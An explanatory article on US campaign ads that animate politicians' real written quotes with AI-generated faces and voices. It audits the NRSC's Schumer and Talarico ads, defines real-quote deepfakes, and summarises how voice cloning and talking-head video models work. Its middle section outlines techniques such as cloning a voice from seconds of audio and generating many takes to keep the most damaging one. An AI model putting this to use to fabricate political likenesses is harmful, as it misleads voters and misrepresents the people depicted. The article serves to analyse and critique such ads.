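# Political ads that put real quotes in AI-generated mouths

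## What are political ads that put real quotes in AI-generated mouths?

Since 2025, campaign groups in the United States have made ads that use an AI-generated face and voice to show an opponent speaking a real quote that the opponent had only written, posted online or given to a print reporter. The two best-known examples come from the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the campaign arm of US Senate Republicans. In October 2025 it posted a 30-second video in which a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeats a remark about the government shutdown that Punchbowl News had published only as text, according to WUFT's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025). In March 2026 it posted a video in which a synthetic James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas, recites the real Talarico's old social media posts with some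 added remarks in between, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026).

A *deepfake* is a realistic video, sound recording or image of a real person, made or altered with AI, that shows something no camera or microphone recorded. Both NRSC ads are *real-quote deepfakes*, because their subjects speak words that the real people wrote or said elsewhere. In an *invented-words deepfake*, the subject speaks lines that the person never wrote or said.

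A *voice clone* is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice and can be generated from any text. Researchers also call it an audio, speech or voice deepfake, according to *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*. *Delivery* means everything about an utterance except its words: the voice, emphasis, pace, expression, gesture, setting and occasion. A printed quote has almost none of this, so whoever animates the quote has to supply it. Schumer's sentence, "Every day gets better for us", was the start of a longer answer in a news article. In the ad, the synthetic Schumer says it repeatedly and grins.

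An *AI label* is an on-screen or spoken notice that an ad contains AI-generated material. The Schumer video had a small transparent mark reading "AI GENERATED" in the bottom right corner, and the YouTube copy also had a notice about "Altered or synthetic content".

### Where the name came from

Political consultant Reed Elman, senior vice president of campaigns at HGCreative, called the practice the "deep-not-so-fake" on a panel of Democrats at the Reed Awards in Charleston, South Carolina. Campaigns & Elections, the trade magazine that runs the awards, reported the remark in *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the ‘Deep-Not-So-Fake’*. The magazine's event listing, *Charleston Gaillard Center*, gives the conference dates as March 11 and 12, 2026. The magazine wrote that the panel took place "last week", so the article must have appeared in the week of March 16.

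By coincidence, the NRSC posted its Talarico ad on March 11 (Prager, 2026, *‘This Should Be Illegal’*), the day the conference opened. The article does not mention that ad. Its examples are the Schumer video, an ad for the mortgage company Fannie Mae that used a clone of Donald Trump's voice, and an Instagram video by a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts containing a fake radio ad with an AI-generated version of Governor Maura Healey's voice.

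These three have less in common than the shared heading suggests. Elman described a narrower category, "synthetic voiceovers, where they were using real quotes", and expected to see more of them. The Schumer video fits that description exactly. The Fannie Mae ad does not, because the cloned voice reads a promotional script, with permission. The name "Not so fake" also suggests that true words make the whole production more or less true, which is what people dispute about these ads. Several of Elman's fellow panellists were much less relaxed about them than he was. "Real-quote deepfake" is clumsier, but it describes the words and the footage separately and leaves the dispute open.

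### Older and newer relatives

Campaigns have long used opponents' words against them, and most ways of doing so don't require AI. The table compares the real-quote deepfake with five related techniques.

| Technique | Are the words real? | Is the recording real? | Did the person consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote shown on screen | Yes | There is no recording of the quote | No |
| Narrator or actor reads the quote | Yes | Yes, but of somebody else | No |
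| Clipped genuine footage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real-quote deepfake | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Invented-words deepfake | No | No | Usually not |
| Authorised voice clone | A script written for the ad | No | Yes |

Political ads have traditionally used the first two techniques for damaging quotes that exist only in print. Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies manipulated media, told the reporters of the WUFT story that the NRSC could have shown a picture of Schumer and laid the quote over it, "as is often done". Gizmodo's *A GOP Account Posted a Chuck Schumer Deepfake* described a cruder version, in which a narrator reads the line in a scary voice while it appears in red letters. The narrator makes the quote sound menacing, but the audience can hear that the tone is the narrator's and not the politician's.

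Clipped footage shows the politician's own delivery. Campaigns do mislead by cutting away context, but the person in the clip did say those words in that way and can choose to stand by the performance. When Senate Republicans circulated a clip of Talarico comparing Christ to a deported immigrant, he reposted it with the comment "I approve this message", and his post outperformed theirs sixfold, according to Flugrath in *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops*. The example is not neutral, since Flugrath is a Democratic-leaning strategist who offers it as a model for other candidates. But Talarico could not have endorsed an AI-generated performance in the same sense, because he would not have given it.

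In the table, a real-quote deepfake differs from a hostile clip only in the middle column. It also differs from an on-screen quote only in that column, because the on-screen quote isn't presented as a recording. So an objection to real-quote deepfakes in particular, rather than to attack ads in general, has to rest on the fabricated recording and on what viewers infer from it. Lack of consent is not enough by itself, since no one asks an opponent's permission to print a quote either.

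Deepfakes with invented words are easier to classify, at least in clear cases. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported on an ad from Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with President Trump, that puts a synthetic Talarico in a dress and has him sing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". The group's writers composed the song, a loose parody of the one in *The Sound of Music*. In a second ad from the group, he is a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary", according to PolitiFact. The NRSC's own Talarico ad is harder to classify because it mixes old posts with new remarks, so different sentences in a single ad can belong in different rows of the table.

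The Fannie Mae ad helps explain the last row. Fannie Mae buys home loans from banks and has been under government control since the financial crisis of 2007–2009. On January 18, 2026, it aired a one-minute ad in which what sounds like Trump promises an "all new Fannie Mae". The voice was a clone reading a text, as a disclaimer in the video acknowledged, and the makers had permission from the Trump administration, according to *An AI-generated version of Trump’s voice is used in ad* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Who cloned the voice remained unknown. A listener who missed the disclaimer would still have believed that the president had read the script himself. But Trump's side had agreed to have the words pass as his, so the clone worked rather like a signature that an aide applies on someone's instructions. D'Innocenzio drew a similar comparison, with some irony, to the autopen, a machine that reproduces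 a person's signature. Trump had complained at length about the Biden administration's use of one.

### The 2023 Trump voice ad

The main American forerunner of the real-quote deepfake also featured Trump's voice, but without his agreement. In July 2023 Never Back Down, a political action committee that supported Florida governor Ron DeSantis for the Republican presidential nomination, released an ad called "Trump Attacks Iowa". In the ad, a synthetic Trump voice read aloud a July 10 post from his platform Truth Social, in which he complained that Iowa's popular Republican governor, Kim Reynolds, was staying neutral in the primary after he had helped her win office. The committee planned to air the ad in Iowa as part of a seven-figure airtime purchase, according to *A pro-Ron DeSantis ad used AI to create Donald Trump’s voice* (Jacobson and Tuquero, 2023).

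CBS News found that the spoken words appeared verbatim in Trump's post, and The Gazette's *Ron DeSantis-aligned PAC uses AI-generated Trump voice in new ad* (2023) noted that the ad showed the text on screen while the voice read it. Lead Stories' *Pro-DeSantis PAC Ad Does NOT Use Real Recording Of Donald Trump's Voice* (2023) reproduces the post, which shows that the voice read only one passage. The ad left out the opening words, "I love Iowa", which would have been awkward under its title. A newspaper advertisement could have made the same cut, but reading the post aloud required further choices. Trump had typed "ENDORSED" in capitals and put "NEUTRAL" in both capitals and quotation marks. Scare quotes have no fixed pronunciation, so a speaker has to convey them through tone or drop them.

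CBS News reported that the ad did not explicitly disclose that the voice wasn't Trump's, though its reporter thought the voice sounded "stilted" and "somewhat robotic". When journalists asked, Never Back Down said it had "utilized technology to give voice to Donald Trump's words". Chris LaCivita, a senior adviser to Trump's campaign, called the ad a "desperate attempt" to deceive the public.

The experts Jacobson and Tuquero consulted were less critical of the ad than LaCivita. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, considered it "not hugely misleading" because it did not twist the message. He was worried about cases in which the text itself is fake and harmful. Farid was reminded of a documentary about the late chef Anthony Bourdain that used AI to have Bourdain's voice read an email he had written. He found that "ethically dubious but not obviously misleading", and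 said he would prefer campaigns for high office to stay well away from such ethical lines. Emma Steiner, a disinformation analyst at the advocacy group Common Cause, accepted that the words were accurate but still called the use of AI concerning, because voters already faced a flood of false information. Only two of the presidential campaigns that the reporters asked about their policies replied. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s campaign ruled out using generative AI to put words in anyone's voice, which would cover real quotes as well as invented ones.

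Two years later, Farid judged the Schumer video more harshly. He said it could not "reasonably be argued" that a deepfake of the senator was the same as an overlaid quote. He did not explain the change of tone, but differences between the ads could account for it. The 2023 Trump ad used a cloned voice but no synthetic face, and it showed on screen the post that the words came from. The Schumer video had a synthetic face that moved and grinned. However, it also had a small AI label, while the Trump ad had none.

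Public opinion from the time is only a limited guide to this sort of ad. In a poll reported in the Associated Press story *Most adults think AI will add to election misinformation in 2024*, 83% of American adults said it would be a bad thing for presidential candidates to use AI to create false or misleading media for political ads. Respondents had to decide for themselves whether a real quote in a fake voice was "false or misleading". One student interviewed for the story objected to deepfakes that make it seem as if a candidate said something "they never said". A supporter of Never Back Down could have fully agreed with him, since the group's ad used a real quote.

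### Must a deepfake deceive?

Definitions of a deepfake differ on what has to be false, so Gizmodo went a little too far when it called the Schumer video a deepfake "by any reasonable definition" even though the words were his own. A 2026 parliamentary briefing from the Australian state of New South Wales, *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*, describes political deepfakes as AI-generated content that depicts a politician "doing or saying something they did not do or say". Schumer did say the sentence, but he did not repeat it to a camera and grin, as the video shows. Whether the video fits this description depends on whether a performance counts as something a person does. The scoping review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* raises the same question, because it describes the common form as a video of a person doing something they did not do. *Warning* defines a deepfake simply as synthetic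 media "produced in the likeness of a person", which clearly includes the Schumer video.

The larger disagreement is over whether a deepfake has to be deceptive. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, collected 826 peer-reviewed publications and found an explicit or implied definition in 659 of them. They used a language model to sort the definitions and checked by hand 120 papers in which its reasoning and its answer conflicted. Deceptive uses figured in 624 of the 659 papers (94.7%) and non-deceptive uses in 110 (16.7%), so about 75 papers allowed for both. These counts show that researchers mostly have deceptive uses in mind when they write about deepfakes. They are weaker evidence that researchers regard deception as essential, since much of this literature is about detecting fakes and would focus on harmful ones under any definition. Another meta-review,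 *Deepfake*, found the existing definitions contradictory and suggested "deep synthesis" as a term that would also cover harmless uses.

The typical deepfake in this literature also works differently from a real-quote deepfake. Liu and colleagues found that 95.3% of the papers with definitions described a transfer from one identity to another, such as putting one person's face on another person's body. In the Schumer ad, the face, voice and quote all correspond to the same man.

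How "deepfake" is defined can settle the argument over real-quote deepfakes before anyone looks at the evidence. If the definition includes deception, a critic who calls the Schumer video a deepfake has already called it deceptive, and the NRSC can reply that the word does not apply because these were Schumer's own words. Defining a deepfake as a realistic, AI-made record of something nobody recorded avoids this problem. That definition covers both the Schumer video and the Fannie Mae ad, and whether either one misled viewers remains a separate question.

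Classifying the NRSC's Schumer video by its maker's intent is also inconclusive. Liu and colleagues count a use as deceptive when its maker means to mislead people about authenticity, and as non-deceptive when the purpose is legitimate and the maker discloses that the content is artificial. The NRSC announced its use of AI in a press release and labeled the video, but Farid thought the label was neither clear nor obvious, particularly to people scrolling through social media. The press release supports calling the video non-deceptive, though the size of the label might justify calling it deceptive. Whatever the NRSC intended, a viewer who saw neither disclosure could have believed that Schumer said the words on camera.

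## How is a written quote turned into a speaking likeness, and what must be invented?

Making a real-quote deepfake takes a line of text, a few seconds of the politician's recorded speech and at least one picture. Free software can turn these into a video, and most of what viewers see and hear comes from neither the quote nor the person. The steps below follow published research systems, mostly from 2025 and 2026. Campaigns may well use commercial products that differ in detail, but those products must also turn written words into a person talking.

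### Choosing and cutting the words

The makers first pick a sentence, decide where it begins and ends, and turn it into a script. They must also decide what a speaker does with hashtags, links and emoji, as with the capitals and scare quotes in Trump's Truth Social post. They can also add repeats and linking remarks at this stage.

Cuts are harder to spot in synthetic speech than in real footage. Flynn, Paier and colleagues (2026) note in *EditYourself* that removing or inserting speech in a recording with ordinary editing tools typically leaves a visible jump or an unnatural movement. A synthetic speaker delivers a shortened quote in one smooth take, with nothing to mark the omission as an ellipsis can in a newspaper.

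The software does not limit a speaker to words he or she really used. For *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences*, a study of deepfake detectors, Gris, Casanova and colleagues (2026) cloned 40 voices from recordings of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies and gave each clone lines that a different speaker had spoken. The same steps produce a deepfake whether the script is a real quote or invented words.

### Cloning the voice

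Politicians leave plenty of material for a voice clone. Gris and colleagues used reference clips of at least ten seconds from the Chamber's public sound archive, where recordings have echoes and uneven microphones. *A Lightweight Pipeline for Noisy Speech Voice Cloning* (2025) starts from a sample of three to ten seconds. Poor sound is also less of an obstacle than it was. On real noisy recordings, the new model in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) scored 76% for similarity to the speaker's voice, against 66% for the older Qwen3-TTS, and got about one word in a hundred wrong.

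*Confucius4-TTS* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a text-to-speech system with the usual parts, which needs only the script and a short clip of the speaker.

1. A speaker encoder turns the clip into a *speaker embedding*, a list of 1,280 numbers that represents the voice. The list is equally long for a short clip and a long one.
2. A model predicts the sound from the script and the embedding. It builds the utterance out of small units, or speech tokens, one after another. For each token it calculates the probabilities p(yᵢ | x, e, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), where x is the text, e is the embedding and the remaining terms are the tokens so far. A second network turns the tokens into a *mel-spectrogram*, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands from moment to moment.
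3. A *vocoder* converts the chart into a waveform, which a loudspeaker can play.

Wang and colleagues trained the system on about 500,000 hours of speech. For each training example, they used one recording of a person as the clip and had the model predict a different recording of the same person. This pushes the embedding towards what the two recordings share, mainly the sound of the voice. The clip's rhythm and intonation do not constrain the output, and the developers consider this an advantage because it leaves the style flexible.

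The clone has the right voice, but the model has to guess the manner of speaking. *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable, stays fairly stable and can often be captured from a few seconds of audio, while speaking rate, pauses, emphasis and intonation vary with the situation and with personal habit. To test whether longer samples help, the researchers cloned 37 speakers and compared each synthetic sentence with a genuine recording of the same words. For English, listeners rated the similarity of delivery at 3.1 out of 5 for a standard model given ten seconds of speech, and 3.5 for an extended version given ten minutes. The gains levelled off beyond about ten minutes. With enough audio, a model can approximate how a politician usually talks, but the recordings can't show how he would have said a sentence that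 he only typed.

Operators can direct how the voice delivers a quote. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which written instructions change the speaking style while the voice stays recognisable. *StressTest* (Yosha, Maimon and Adi, 2025) found that putting asterisks around a word usually made OpenAI's speech software stress it, although the software still often misplaced or omitted stress. The choice of clip can also affect delivery. The system by Wang and colleagues has a second mode that continues directly from the clip and its transcript, and systems of this kind carry over more of the original rhythm and style. A shouted rally speech and a quiet interview could therefore produce quite different readings of the same quote.

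If nobody specifies how a line should be spoken, its delivery depends partly on chance. In *Measuring Prosody Diversity in Zero-Shot TTS*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2025) had seven speech systems produce each line five times from the same text and voice sample, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. The versions differed in pitch, rhythm and stress, though some systems stayed close to an averaged, over-smooth reading. An ad maker can therefore generate twenty takes and keep the most damaging one.

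A human performer can also supply the delivery. *Understanding Audiovisual Deepfake Detection* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2024) describes *voice conversion*, in which one person speaks the line and software changes the voice into somebody else's. How much of the performer's rhythm is kept depends on the system. Conversion worked less well than text-to-speech in the Brazilian tests, where the best systems of each type had median word error rates of 6.2% and 2.6%, respectively.

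The remaining faults are mostly in delivery. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, asked three listeners what had helped them tell real recordings from clones. All three mentioned the clones' lack of background sounds and their steady speaking rate, since real speakers speed up and slow down within a sentence. Two noticed that the clones lacked breathing and microphone noise, and two found them emotionally flatter. The panel was tiny, but timing and intonation were also weak points in automatic measurements.

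Speech models also sometimes repeat, skip or invent words. A rough automatic test by Baroudi and colleagues flagged between 2.5% and 4.1% of the Qwen3-TTS clips for such errors, but their own audit showed that the test overcounts. In a real-quote deepfake, one extra word would make the quote false, though an editor who listens to the take should catch it.

Cloned voices can also sound too clean. Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, observed that some leading speech systems make a voice sound as if it was recorded in a studio. Their own model copied more of the sample's acoustic quirks, but it got 5.8% of the words wrong, compared with roughly 1% for the speech systems. Studio acoustics make a quote sound like a prepared statement, even if the politician said it to a reporter in a corridor.

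### Making the face move

Most systems produce the sound first, then fit the picture to it. Ad makers can animate a still image or alter the mouth in existing footage.

*Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026), from the Moscow research group Kandinsky Lab, is a current example of the still-image method. The operator supplies one picture, the speech and a written prompt about how the person talks and which emotions he or she shows. *Wan-S2V* (2025) works from the same kinds of input. The Kandinsky model produces five seconds at a time, or 125 frames:

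1. It starts with random noise in a compressed numerical form of video.
2. It removes the noise in a series of steps. The picture guides identity, appearance and scene, and the prompt guides manner and emotion. Each moment of the video draws on the matching slice of sound, which keeps the lips in time.
3. A decoder turns the result into ordinary frames.
4. For the next five seconds, the model receives the same picture plus a compressed record of the frames it has just made, so that the person does not jump to a new pose.

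Training works in the opposite direction. The developers took a real clip z₀, mixed it with noise ε to get (1 − t)z₀ + tε, with t between 0 and 1, and trained the model to predict the difference ε − z₀. A model that can do this at every noise level can turn pure noise into a clean video step by step. The training set had 1.17 million clips of people speaking. Another AI model was instructed to caption each clip by describing the lips, small movements of the facial muscles, the head and the posture. Training on these captions lets a word like "grinning" in a prompt control the face in the video.

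A printed quote doesn't describe the speaker's expressions or gestures, so the operator usually writes a prompt describing them, though software can write it too. ByteDance's *OmniHuman-1.5* (Jiang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to generate a description of the speaker's persona, emotion and intent from the picture and the sound, and a second to turn that description into a shot-by-shot plan of expressions and actions. Earlier systems mostly matched the lips to the sound and added simple, repetitive gestures. With the newer kind, the politician will appear to feel something even if the ad maker gives no thought to how the politician feels about the quote.

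Altering existing footage requires less invention. Flynn and colleagues mark a box around the lower face, replace only that area with noise and have the model fill it in to match the new speech. Everything outside the box stays as recorded, including the gaze, head movements, clothes and room, but it comes from another occasion. For example, eyebrows raised at a joke might now accompany a remark about a government shutdown.

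Flynn and colleagues also explain that one still image cannot show everything about a face in motion, so models tend to make up teeth, wrinkles, facial hair or gestures, and the likeness can drift as the video gets longer. In *TalkVerse* (2025), a setting that improves the lip-sync also worsens the picture and weakens the movement.

The Texas Tribune (2026) found such faults in campaign ads. Kat Wall, a Republican candidate for the state House, used a synthetic version of her opponent, Angelia Orr, in which the lips did not match the voice and the teeth were the wrong shape. The clothes and setting closely resembled those in an interview Orr had given four years earlier, and the makers may have worked from that footage or from a still. A video that Senator John Cornyn posted, with a synthetic version of his rival Wesley Hunt, had blurred signs and an oddly folded flag, and it looked too polished.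 The NRSC's Talarico ad was better made. Dale reports in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico* that Farid noticed only "a slight misalignment between audio and video".

Models are also starting to generate sound and picture together. The model by Mikheev and colleagues does this from a written description and a short voice sample.

Software costs are unlikely to stop a campaign. Kandinsky Lab used 256 graphics processors to train its larger model, but it gives both models away under a licence that allows commercial use. Wang and colleagues have also released their voice system. A campaign would still need computing time, though one version of the larger Kandinsky model runs 5.4 times as fast as the original. It would also need people to write the prompts, choose between takes and edit the result.

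### Setting, sound, captions and label

Editing gives the talking figure a setting and an occasion. The backdrop may come from the original picture, a prompt or separate footage. Music and sound effects influence how the audience takes the words. According to Reuters, the Talarico ad put the figure in front of a Texas flag and had a voice whisper "white men" after the figure said it. Flugrath pointed out that the ad also covered Talarico's mouth with his own posts, and argued that this made him harder to read. A caption over the mouth also hides any fault in the lip-sync.

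Captions can also restore some of the information that the synthetic performance removes. A caption with the quote's date and source would let viewers know that the politician wrote it in a post, or said it to a newspaper, years before the apparent recording. The ad's makers add the AI label last, and they choose its wording, size, contrast, position and duration. Small, faint lettering in a corner and a full-width notice both technically disclose the use of AI.

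### What the text leaves open

A written quote provides the words and their order, and its punctuation gives a few hints about pauses. The model or the people operating it must supply everything in the table.

| Feature of delivery | What the quote does not settle | What usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch and intonation | Whether the line rises, falls or stays flat | Speech model, voice sample, random seed |
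| Stress | Which word stands out | Speech model or a mark in the script |
| Pace and pauses | Whether the speaker hurries, hesitates or savours a phrase | Speech model, style instruction, editing |
| Tone and loudness | Whether the speaker sounds angry, tired, amused or confiding | Voice sample or style instruction |
| Expression | Whether the face is grave, warm or gleeful | Video prompt or planning software |
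| Gaze | Whether the speaker looks at the camera, a reporter or a crowd | Picture, prompt or source footage |
| Gesture and posture | Whether the body is still, relaxed or emphatic | Video model or source footage |
| Place and clothing | Where the speaker is and how formal the occasion looks | Picture, prompt or source footage |
| Audience | Whether the words are for voters, allies or nobody in particular | Gaze, setting and sound together |

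No setting of these controls is neutral. Even a flat voice and a blank face can come across as indifference when the remark is about other people's hardship. The delivery in a deepfake also passes for the politician's own, unlike a narrator's tone.

If a politician spoke the quoted words to a print reporter, a synthetic version can get the original delivery wrong, even though readers never heard it. A typed post has no original delivery to compare with, but a synthetic one can still suit or misrepresent the author's attitude.

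### One sentence, six versions

Changing only which words a speaker stresses can change what listeners take a sentence to mean. Yosha and colleagues collected sentences with at least two possible meanings and had a professional actor record each one with different words stressed. When listeners heard 100 of these recordings and chose between two interpretations, 92.6% of their answers matched the meaning the actor intended. The researchers chose sentences whose meaning depends on stress, so most political quotes are probably less sensitive to it, but Schumer's "Every day gets better for us" seems sensitive enough. What follows illustrates the possibilities and is not a finding about how audiences respond.

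Suppose the synthetic speaker stresses the first word: "*Every* day gets better for us." This suggests that there have been no bad days so far. If his face is grave, he could be a party leader assuring nervous colleagues that the plan is still working. If he grins, he seems to be counting the days with pleasure, and perhaps hoping for more.

"Every day gets *better* for us" sounds like a reply to someone who expected things to get worse. A grave delivery makes it a rebuttal to opponents who thought the speaker's side would weaken, while a grin makes it more of a celebration, as if he were enjoying his good luck.

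Stressing the last word, as in "Every day gets better for *us*", contrasts "us" with somebody who is doing less well. A grave speaker might be reluctantly admitting that his party is gaining while other people suffer. The grinning speaker knows about those people too and doesn't mind. During a shutdown, viewers could easily assume those people are federal workers going without pay.

The printed context makes some of these versions more plausible than others. According to The Washington Times (2025), Schumer had just said that Democrats had prepared for a fight over health care and that Republicans expected them to give in within "a day or two". That fits a confident rebuttal that stresses "better" or perhaps "every", though it does not prove that he kept a straight face. A fact-checker who compared only the words with the article would still find all six versions accurate, including the one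 in which he is delighted that others are suffering.

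## What was real and what was invented in the Schumer, Talarico and Paxton ads?

Defenders of all three ads say the politician really said it. In the NRSC's Schumer ad, Schumer did say every word the synthetic senator speaks. In the NRSC's Talarico ad, about five words in six come from Talarico's posts. The defence is weakest for the ad that Ken Paxton's campaign released in September 2026. Paxton is the Texas attorney general and Talarico's Republican opponent, and his ad joins remarks from different occasions, rewords some of them and connects them with mock scripture.

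An ad can also quote someone accurately but leave out what came before or after. The delivery is invented in all three ads. Both ads about Talarico also contain *added commentary*, remarks that an ad's makers write for the synthetic speaker and place around the real quotes.

### Schumer: one sentence, repeated

"Every day gets better for us" comes from an article that Punchbowl News published on October 9, 2025, eight days before the NRSC posted its ad. According to NPR, Schumer immediately explained that things were improving "because we've thought about this long in advance" and that Democrats had known health care "would be the focal point on Sept. 30". He then said the Republicans' "whole theory" was to "threaten us, bamboozle us" until Democrats gave in after a day or two.

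The ad omits this explanation and gives no other reason in words for the days getting better, but its images suggest one. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the ad includes genuine footage of military service members in line at a food bank. Alongside that footage, "better for us" sounds like a comment on the service members' hardship.

A critic could quote Schumer's full answer and still call it callous. He described the shutdown as going well for his party, and the Associated Press took him to be suggesting that Democrats would gain more politically the longer it lasted. But the missing sentences help a reader decide whether he was gloating or saying that a plan had worked, and without them viewers have only the synthetic face and voice to judge from.

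The synthetic Schumer appears in harshly lit footage of the Senate halls, which NOTUS identified as AI-generated. He keeps repeating the sentence, so an opening remark to a reporter becomes something like a slogan. The ad ends with a close-up of his wide grin, which the Associated Press called "artistic license", in contrast to the NRSC's suggestion that it was merely visualizing his words. As he smiles, a narrator says that the shutdown "is making things worse across America and Democrats love it". Nothing in the quoted answer supports "love it". Viewers can tell that the narrator is giving the NRSC's opinion, but the smile makes Schumer appear to agree.

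The NRSC also moved the quote forward in time. Punchbowl had published the remark in the second week of the shutdown, but the NRSC's caption on X introduced it with "Week 3 of the Schumer Shutdown". This small change makes an old comment look like Schumer's reaction to the latest news.

Viewers could not tell from the mark in the corner or YouTube's notice which parts were real and which were invented. According to the notice, sound or visuals "were significantly edited or digitally generated", so someone who read it could reasonably have concluded that the NRSC had made up the quote too.

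Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, defended the ad by saying, "These are Chuck Schumer's own words". She told the Associated Press that video let voters "see and hear it themselves", and told NPR by email that it let them see and hear "how proud he is of his shutdown". The words are Schumer's, but her remark about pride concerns his delivery, which the NRSC generated, so voters saw the NRSC's portrayal of his pride. Schumer's office did not respond to NPR and referred NOTUS to the Democrats' Senate campaign committee, which did not immediately respond.

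### Talarico: five posts and six added remarks

The NRSC published a transcript of its Talarico ad on March 11, 2026, so anyone can compare the script with Talarico's posts. In a release with the transcript, the NRSC wrote that it had used AI "to visualize Talarico reading his own words". Tuquero (2026) confirmed in the PolitiFact article *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* that the posts are genuine. The wording of the posts matches the transcript where newspapers quote them. Four posts date from 2021 and one from 2013, according to CNN's Dale.

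A narrator opens the 85-second ad by announcing "a dramatic reading of James Talarico's most memorable tweets" and closes it with almost the same phrase. The tweets also appear on screen. The ad therefore makes clear that the words began as written posts, whereas a viewer of the Schumer ad could easily miss where its words came from. But the only reader shown is a lifelike Talarico in a blazer and open-collared shirt, who looks into the camera and seems to have agreed to perform his old tweets.

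He also comments on them. The table lists his lines in the order of the ad and shows which words came from the posts and which the NRSC added.

| Post | Words from the post | Added remark | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Radicalized white men", 2021 | 12 | "Oh I remember this one" before it, "So true, so true" after it | 9 |
| Pronouns on business cards, 2021 | 43 | "Oh I love this one too!" before it | 6 |
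| "God is non-binary", 2021 | 20 | "Oh this one is touching" before it | 5 |
| "There but for the grace of God go I", 2021 | 48 | "Should have been a preacher" after it | 5 |
| Planned Parenthood march, 2013 | 20 | "Oh and best for last!" before it | 5 |
| **Total** | **143** | | **30** |

In the transcript, the synthetic Talarico speaks 173 words, of which the NRSC added 30, or 17%. This counts a contraction, a hyphenated word or a year as one word, and treats a remark as added if it comes from none of the five posts. The added remarks are short, so they make up a larger share of his sentences, six of 17. The count excludes another 28 words spoken by the narrator and a second off-screen voice. The transcript may be slightly off, since Dale quotes one line as "so touching" where the NRSC has "touching". Including the extra word would make the count 31 out of 174.

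Dale found no evidence that the real Talarico made these remarks. They account for only a sixth of the words, but viewers learn how he supposedly feels about the posts mostly from them. The AI-generated Talarico remembers the posts fondly, loves them and finds them touching. The strongest remark is "So true, so true", in which he reaffirms in 2026, without reservation, something the real Talarico wrote five years earlier. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the real Talarico told The New York Times that month that he still held the principles behind his old comments but "probably would have said them differently". He was therefore more guarded in interviews than the NRSC made him appear.

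The line "Should have been a preacher" works in a similar way. Talarico is a seminarian who hopes to become a Presbyterian minister. In the ad, he finishes reading a post about racism and admires his own gift for sermons.

#### What the posts were about

The line about "radicalized white men" and the passage beginning "There but for the grace of God go I" come from a single thread. Talarico wrote it in response to the shootings that killed eight people at three Atlanta spas on March 16, 2021, according to Fox News. Just before the line the NRSC used, he listed the victims of three attacks, starting with "Black Americans in a church". The next post linked to a CNN article about a Department of Homeland Security report from Trump's first term. The report found that white supremacist extremists were the deadliest domestic terror threat, according to The Texas Tribune. Talarico then argued that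 online platforms lead users from "funny memes to white nationalist propaganda", and that schools should do something about it.

The ad puts the posts about pronouns and God between two parts of the thread, the line about terrorism and "There but for the grace of God go I". The synthetic Talarico speaks 78 words between them, ending by saying that God is non-binary. When he then calls himself "susceptible to the same radicalization", viewers can't easily tell which radicalization he means. In the thread, Talarico was saying that racist propaganda could have drawn him in too when he was young, and that his upbringing had protected him.

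The NRSC had reason to know the background. Fox News wrote about the thread in September 2025, when Talarico entered the race, and quoted the list of victims. Rodriguez gave a comment for that article.

The second off-screen voice shortens the quotes further. In the transcript, it repeats "White men" and "White boy" after the synthetic Talarico says them, and it reads out "#txlege", a tag for posts about the Texas legislature. Flugrath also heard it repeat "pronouns", a repetition missing from the transcript. Talarico's sentence was about *radicalized* white men, so repeating only "White men" shifts the accusation to white men in general. The NRSC also dropped "radicalized" in its press release, accusing him of "calling white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat to our country". Chris LaCivita, who had objected to the synthetic Trump voice in 2023, called the original sentence "Great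 ad copy". By then he was running a political action committee that supported Senator Cornyn.

The "God is non-binary" post describes something Talarico said on the floor of the Texas House in 2021, while arguing with Republican colleagues over a bill about transgender children in school sports. He cited the Book of Genesis and said that God was "both masculine and feminine, and everything in between". He later called the wording "provocative" and said his point was that God is beyond gender. The NRSC's ad replaced the original speech with an AI-generated Talarico who reads the post in a relaxed tone and seems touched by it.

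Talarico's 2013 post begins "This video brings back memories" and recalls that he was the only teenage boy at a Planned Parenthood march in 2004. He was presumably sharing or linking to a video. In the 2026 ad, the AI-generated Talarico says the line to the camera, so "this video" either refers to nothing or seems to mean the ad itself. The NRSC follows this mild reminiscence with a scream known as "FAHH", which makes it sound humiliating. According to Flugrath, TikTok users add the scream to clips of painful hits and embarrassing failures.

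The transcript contains nothing about immigration, but NRSC spokeswoman Samantha Cantrell said in the release that voters would reject Talarico's statements "advocating for open borders", along with those on gender and religion.

#### The label and the responses

By Dale's timing, the words "AI GENERATED" appear in small type in the bottom right corner for about three seconds near the start, in even smaller and fainter letters for more than a minute while the synthetic Talarico speaks, and in slightly larger and darker letters for the last five seconds. The label is therefore faintest during the most convincingly fake part of the ad. As in the Schumer ad, it does not distinguish the quotes from the lines that the NRSC wrote, which matters more here because some of the spoken words are invented.

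A source familiar with the NRSC's thinking told Dale, "These are Talarico's real words", and said that "all we have done is visualize them". The transcript contradicts that second claim. The source had no comment on the added remarks. Rodriguez did not address them either, and said that Democrats were "panicking after hearing James Talarico's own words".

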